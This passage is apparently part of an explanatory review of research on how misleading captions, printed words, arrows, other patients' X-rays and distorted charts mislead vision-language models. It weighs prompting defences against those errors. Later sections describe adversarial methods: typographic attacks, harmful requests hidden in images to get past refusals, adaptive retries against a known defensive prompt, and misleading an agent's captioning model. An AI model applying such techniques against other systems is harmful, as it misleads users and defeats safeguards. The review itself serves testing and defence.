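Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 125 items whose captions a person had written to tempt the model towards a wrong option. The captions changed 9.1% of Gemini's correct answers and 11.7% of Claude's, compared with an average of 27.4% for the seven open models. Models that read the images better generally switched less. Across the open models, the fitted line is

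switch-to-wrong rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × image-only accuracy

with both quantities in per cent. It predicts a rate of about 11% for a model with 60% accuracy and 4% for one with 90%. Reducing the resolution of the images, which lowered accuracy within a single model, produced the same pattern.

Stronger models may therefore have less to gain from these prompts, but this is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test any defences on the two commercial models. On the open models, telling the model that the caption might be irrelevant and that it should judge from the image didn't help. The average switch-to-wrong rate rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.3% on the main test set and from 27.4% to 29.9% on the human-written captions. Fine-tuning roughly halved both rates.

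### A small calibration test

Since the best prompt depends on the model and the text, Lai and Huang recommend a small calibration set that matches the intended use. They don't specify a procedure, but the paired design of the X-ray benchmark suggests one:

1. Collect about 200 images from the application, write questions that refer explicitly to the image, and have a person confirm the answers.
2. Prepare an accurate, a misleading and an irrelevant text for each question, in the style of the real source. The misleading text should support a specific wrong answer.
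3. Run the joint prompt, the visual-priority instruction, evidence separation and S2VA with every text. Run the same questions without text too, keeping the other instructions as similar as possible.
4. For each prompt, record accuracy with each kind of text and the switch-to-wrong rate.

Test images should match the quality of those users will send. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that blurring images lowered Qwen3's image-only accuracy gradually, but made the model shift sharply towards conflicting text. A test on clean images could therefore miss much of the problem. Generated questions also need checking. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions a model could answer from exactly one source, they discarded 74.5% of the candidates.

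To choose a prompt, the developer needs a rough estimate of m, the share of supplied texts that mislead. Leaving irrelevant text aside, if a prompt has accuracy g with accurate text and b with misleading text, then

expected accuracy = (1 − m)·g + m·b

Suppose the joint prompt scores 90% with accurate text and 60% with misleading text, while S2VA scores 84% and 78%. If 5% of the texts are misleading, the joint prompt scores higher overall, 88.5% to 83.7%. S2VA scores higher if more than 25% are misleading. When the developer can't estimate this share, or when a misled answer would be especially harmful, it may be safer to choose the prompt that scores higher with misleading text.

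With 200 questions, the test can detect only fairly large differences between two prompts. The comparison depends on the questions answered correctly with only one of them. If there are 40 such questions, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 13, which is a seven-point difference in accuracy, would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If the difference is smaller, the developer has reason to choose the cheaper prompt. Comparing several prompts makes it more likely that the top score is due to luck, so the developer should confirm the choice on fresh questions. The developer should also repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model or the text starts to come from a different source.

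## What if the misleading content is in the image, or comes from an attacker?

Context-blind description relies on the misleading content being in the supplied text, which an application can keep out of the first call. If someone has printed false words on the picture, or drawn an arrow in the wrong place on an X-ray, the describing call receives them too, because they are part of the image V in D = VLM(V, Q).

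The later steps can make this worse. Suppose a photograph shows a fork in a bowl of soup, and someone has printed "spoon" across it. If the first call returns "a spoon in a bowl of soup", S2VA's second call has no image to check it against, and its rules favour the description if the first call is confident. The first call probably will be confident, because printed letters are usually sharp. A visual-priority instruction has a similar weakness, because the printed word is part of the image that the model is supposed to trust.

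The describing call could also return "a fork in a bowl of soup, with the word 'spoon' printed over it". That description would protect the answer, because it distinguishes what the picture shows from what someone wrote on it. How often a model draws this distinction depends on the kind of misleading content.

### The same passage as text and as a picture of text

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether it matters if a false or surprising passage is given as text or as an image of the same text. They gave 13 models passages that contradicted what each model remembered. To find out what a model remembered, they asked it each question five times without a passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They counted a model as following the passage only if all three of its responses gave the passage's answer.

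If r_I is the share of questions on which a model follows the image and r_T the share on which it follows the text, their measure is

G = 100 · (r_I − r_T) / (r_I + r_T)

A positive G means that the model follows the passage more often when it appears as an image than as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 42.86 on one of the two datasets, so it followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text. GPT-5.4's G of 15.29 means it followed the image about 1.4 times as often. Nine of the 13 models followed the image more often on each dataset, though the difference was small for most of the open ones. Both LLaVA models followed the text more often, and GPT-4o favoured the image on one dataset and the text on the other.

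A false passage doesn't generally become less convincing when it arrives as a screenshot or a scanned page. But it is harder to keep from the model, because an application that removes only the supplied text will leave the passage in the image.

Lee, Yoon and Kim also gave the models two false passages at once, one as text and one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. These are the values of G on the same dataset, with the two passages in either order:

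| Model | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 |
| InternVL3-38B | −21 | +85 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

Eight of the 13 models changed which source they favoured when the order changed, and seven of those eight favoured whichever came last. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in Phi-3.5, which relied more on text when the text came first. So developers can't assume that putting the image first will reduce the text's influence.

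An instruction to consider text and images jointly had equally uneven effects. It brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to balance, moving G from −69 to −18 with the image first and from +74 to +46 with the text first. In GPT-5.4, it raised G from +2 to +71 with the image first and from +63 to +80 with the text first. With the image first, GPT-5.4 went from following the two sources about equally to following the image about six times as often as the text. Balance wouldn't have made the answers right, since both passages were false.

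Highlighting the words that contained the answer changed the models' preferences much more than recolouring the whole passage did. In a separate safety test on three open models, putting harmful requests into images raised the share of requests that produced harmful content by about seven percentage points on average. That test concerned refusals, not visual facts, but it also suggests that a safeguard for text may work less well when the same words appear in an image.

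### Another patient's X-ray, or an arrow in the wrong place

Images can mislead without containing words. Lee and colleagues (a different group) also tested two kinds of visual context on the ten models in their chest X-ray benchmark, *MC-CXR*. One was an earlier X-ray, from the same patient or from another patient who had the finding that the misleading documents implied. The other was an arrow on the current X-ray, pointing at the real finding or somewhere else.

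| Visual context | Switch-to-wrong rate, accurate version | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading version | Switches to the implied finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

These shares are not far above the roughly 9% expected by chance. Across all switched answers, 17.6% matched the implied finding when the misleading context was visual, compared with 74.6% when it was text. So the visual context mostly made the models abandon a correct answer without leading them to a particular wrong one.

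Part of this difference may arise because a misleading note names or clearly implies a finding, whereas a model has to recognise the finding in another patient's X-ray before it can be misled by it. The ten models often missed findings in the current X-rays, so they probably missed many in the earlier X-rays too. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the models could recognise the implied finding from the misleading image alone.

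Another patient's X-ray caused only 6.5 points more switching than the patient's own, so most of its effect may have come from simply adding a second image. Misplaced arrows caused 19.3 points more switching than correct ones, but the two sets of images weren't the same. The researchers could place a correct arrow only where there was an abnormality, so 163 images had a correct arrow and 199 had a misplaced one. The larger set apparently included normal X-rays, where any arrow wrongly suggests an abnormality.

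These two cases need different defences. The earlier X-ray is a separate file, so a developer can leave it out of the describing call, as with a misleading note, and can check that it belongs to the right patient before using it at all. An arrow is part of the current image, so no prompt can withhold it. It is better to send the unannotated original, if the application still has it. The visual-priority instruction, which Lee and colleagues tried only on misleading text, may not help with an arrow, since the arrow and the finding are both in the image.

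### When the photograph is the distraction

Sometimes the question is about the text, and the image is added context. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how easily a word brings a mental image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with existing human ones. In some runs, the prompt included a photograph that a search tool had retrieved for the word. The photographs were therefore chosen to match the word, but the question was about the word in general.

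Both models rated hard-to-picture words as easier to picture when given photographs from ImageNet than when given none. On these words, the photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL's root-mean-square error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors, from 1.64 to 2.34 points, and Gemma 3's from 1.66 to 2.67. For words that are easy to picture, the photographs slightly reduced Qwen2.5-VL's error, from 1.11 to 1.01.

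Photographs influence people's ratings too, but less. Jiang and colleagues had 50 people rate a sample of 500 words, with either a white image or a photograph. With photographs, the participants' error on the hard-to-picture words rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 1.62 to 2.32 on the same words.

The researchers then tried five instructions on Qwen2.5-VL, including one that warned the model that the image might be irrelevant and told it to rate only the word. On average, the instructions reduced the mean absolute error on hard-to-picture words by about 0.1 points. This is small compared with the 0.7 points that the photographs had added to the root-mean-square error, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

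The effect on the most vulnerable words varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, although Jiang and colleagues describe the benefit as robust across wordings. Two of the five wordings reduced the error on hard-to-picture words by 0.29 to 0.39 points, one had almost no effect, and two increased the error by as much as 0.20 points. In a second task, where the model rated the concreteness of words from 1 to 5, the instructions reduced the error for abstract words by about 0.1 points on average but increased it for concrete words by 0.23. As with instructions to ignore supplied text, the model also lost help that the added material would have given it.

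### Why a table can protect against a misleading chart

With misleading charts, a description can remove the very feature that causes the error. Consider a bar chart of sales that rise from 100 to 104, with a vertical axis that starts at 98. The bars are 2 and 6 units tall, so the second looks three times as high as the first. In general, if the axis starts at m, the bars for the values y₁ and y₂ have the height ratio

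apparent ratio = (y₂ − m) / (y₁ − m)

A table that lists sales of 100 and 104 has no axis, so a model that answers from the table can calculate that sales rose by 4%. The description protects the answer because it keeps the data without the chart's misleading form.

Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*. They collected 143 misleading charts with 17 kinds of distortion, and 124 sound ones. Nineteen models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 26.4% accuracy on the misleading charts, close to the 25.6% expected from random guessing. GPT-5-mini, released in 2025, reached 53.2%, compared with 81.5% on the sound charts.

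The researchers then tried several corrections on three open models. In the table method, the VLM extracted the data from the chart without seeing the question. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered from the table alone. In the redrawing method, the same language model wrote code to draw a new chart from the table, and the VLM answered from the new chart. Each cell below gives accuracy on misleading charts, then on sound ones.

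| What the answering model received | Qwen2-VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 22.4% / 48.4% | 24.5% / 56.5% | 23.8% / 57.3% |
| Chart and a warning naming the flaw | 23.1% / 50.8% | 29.4% / 55.7% | 24.5% / 57.3% |
| Chart and extracted table | 28.0% / 50.0% | 21.0% / 46.8% | 25.9% / 50.8% |
| Extracted table only | 42.0% / 41.1% | 39.9% / 47.6% | 44.1% / 52.4% |
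| Redrawn chart | 32.2% / 46.0% | 39.2% / 53.2% | 25.9% / 52.4% |

Answering from the table alone raised accuracy on the misleading charts by 15 to 20 points, but only to 40–44%. It also lowered accuracy on sound charts by 5 to 9 points, because some tables contained wrong values or lacked information. The gain is unlikely to have come from a better answering model, since that should have raised accuracy on sound charts too.

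Keeping the original chart next to the table removed most or all of the benefit. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on the image than on the table. This is a strong argument for withholding the image from the answering call when the image is misleading. The warning did little even though it named the exact flaw in each chart, which a developer wouldn't normally know in advance.

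The method works only if the model can read the data correctly despite the distortion. Tonglet and colleagues checked InternVL2.5-8B's tables by hand for the most common kinds:

| Distortion | Charts | Tables extracted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Value labels that don't match the drawing | 7 | 85.7% |
| Axis that doesn't start at zero | 21 | 81.0% |
| Uneven intervals on an axis | 12 | 50.0% |
| Axis that runs in the opposite direction | 26 | 15.4% |
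| Three-dimensional effects | 12 | 8.3% |
| Two different vertical axes | 8 | 0.0% |

The model can usually read each bar's value against the scale when an axis is truncated, so the distortion affects only the impression that the bars give. A reversed axis tends to make the model misread the values, and the table carries the error into the answer. Tonglet and colleagues list reversed axes among the distortions that a table eliminates, but by their own count the table was usually wrong for those charts. Even a perfect table can't correct some other distortions. For example, if someone has charted only the years that support a claim, the table will omit the other years too.

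Some of the gain was also accidental. In a manual check of 30 misleading charts per model, 14 of the 39 correct answers were based on faulty tables. This typically happened when the correct option was "not enough information" and the extracted table was missing some values.

The results may not carry over to stronger models. When GPT-5-mini extracted the tables and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B answered from them, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on sound ones. A fairer test would have GPT-5-mini answer from its own tables. If most charts are sound, redrawing may be safer for developers with a weaker model. Redrawing raised Ovis1.6-9B's accuracy by 14.7 points on misleading charts and lowered it by 3.3 on sound ones, though it barely helped InternVL2.5-8B.

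### Words written on pictures

A typographic attack adds misleading words to an image. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set of 20,000 such images, with questions about objects, colours, counts and everyday knowledge. For each question, the researchers printed a randomly chosen wrong answer on the picture and asked the model to reply with only an option's letter. The added words reduced the performance of early open models by 42.07% on average.

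Cheng and colleagues found that asking the models for more description helped them produce the visual details they needed. Using this and related findings, they reduced the average loss to 13.90%. This is encouraging for describe-then-answer, but the description may not be the only cause of the reduction, and the models date from 2023.

A demonstration with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, suggests why describing the image first might help. When the only options were "cat" and "dog", CLIP could mistake a cat with the word "dog" on it for a dog. It chose correctly once the options included a cat with the word "dog" written on it. CLIP had evidently encoded both the animal and the word, but neither of the original options covered both. A model that must answer with one letter is limited in the same way, but it could mention both in a description.

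A describing prompt could therefore ask for any visible writing in a separate list from the objects and their properties. The answering call would then receive "spoon" labelled as a printed word and the fork labelled as an object. This defence is inferred from how the attack works and has not been tested. The final prompt would also have to explain when writing counts as evidence, because a question about what a sign says should be answered from the words on it.

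Researchers have mostly looked for defences other than prompting. According to *Dyslexify* (2025), earlier defences for CLIP involved fine-tuning the model or training additional components. A user who can only write prompts for a commercial model can't use those methods.

*QuISE* (2026) describes a defence that edits the words in an image before the VLM receives it and needs no access to the model's internals. Of the four kinds of replacement compared, words unrelated to both the question and the image gave the strongest protection. Like redrawing a chart, this changes the misleading content instead of warning the model about it. *QuISE* processes every image without first checking for an attack, so developers should check that it preserves the text in documents, labels and signs that users need to ask about.

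### An attacker who knows the prompt

All of these tests use misleading material prepared in advance, but a real attacker can adapt it. Cheng and colleagues chose their wrong words at random, while an attacker can choose words especially likely to mislead a particular model. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), the target model itself generated the misleading text, which reduced classification accuracy by up to 33%. The false claims in ConText-VQA were also chosen to seem plausible to the models.

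Those attacks were fitted to the model. An attacker who also knows the defensive prompt can write material to get around it, see whether it works and try again. The experiments on describe-then-answer, evidence separation, S2VA and visual-priority instructions didn't include such an attacker, so their results measure resistance only to the particular sets of errors they tested. Even without such an attacker, results can change considerably, as Lai and Huang found when a different model wrote the false texts.

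A simple calculation shows why a good score on a fixed test can be misleading. Suppose a prompt fails on a share p of attempts, and an attacker can make k independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. The probability of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a prompt stops 90% of attempts (p = 0.1), at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. This assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Some images may resist every attempt, which would make the true figure lower, but an attacker who learns from each failure could make it higher.

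Two-call prompts also let an attacker target the description. When the answering call receives only a description, anyone who can make it false controls all the visual information in that call. The same applies to an agent, a program that takes actions such as clicking or buying, if it relies on captions from a separate model. An attacker only has to mislead the captioning model, even if the model that makes the decisions would have read the image correctly.

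Keeping the image in the second call lets that model notice a false description. But the misleading chart results show that the same image can mislead the second call as well. A developer could instead compare descriptions from two different models and have a person review any disagreements. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and words printed clearly on a picture might mislead both.

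Developers can measure the risk by giving testers the full prompt and a fixed number of attempts per image. They should record the share of images on which any attempt succeeded, because an average over all attempts would hide the advantage of retrying.
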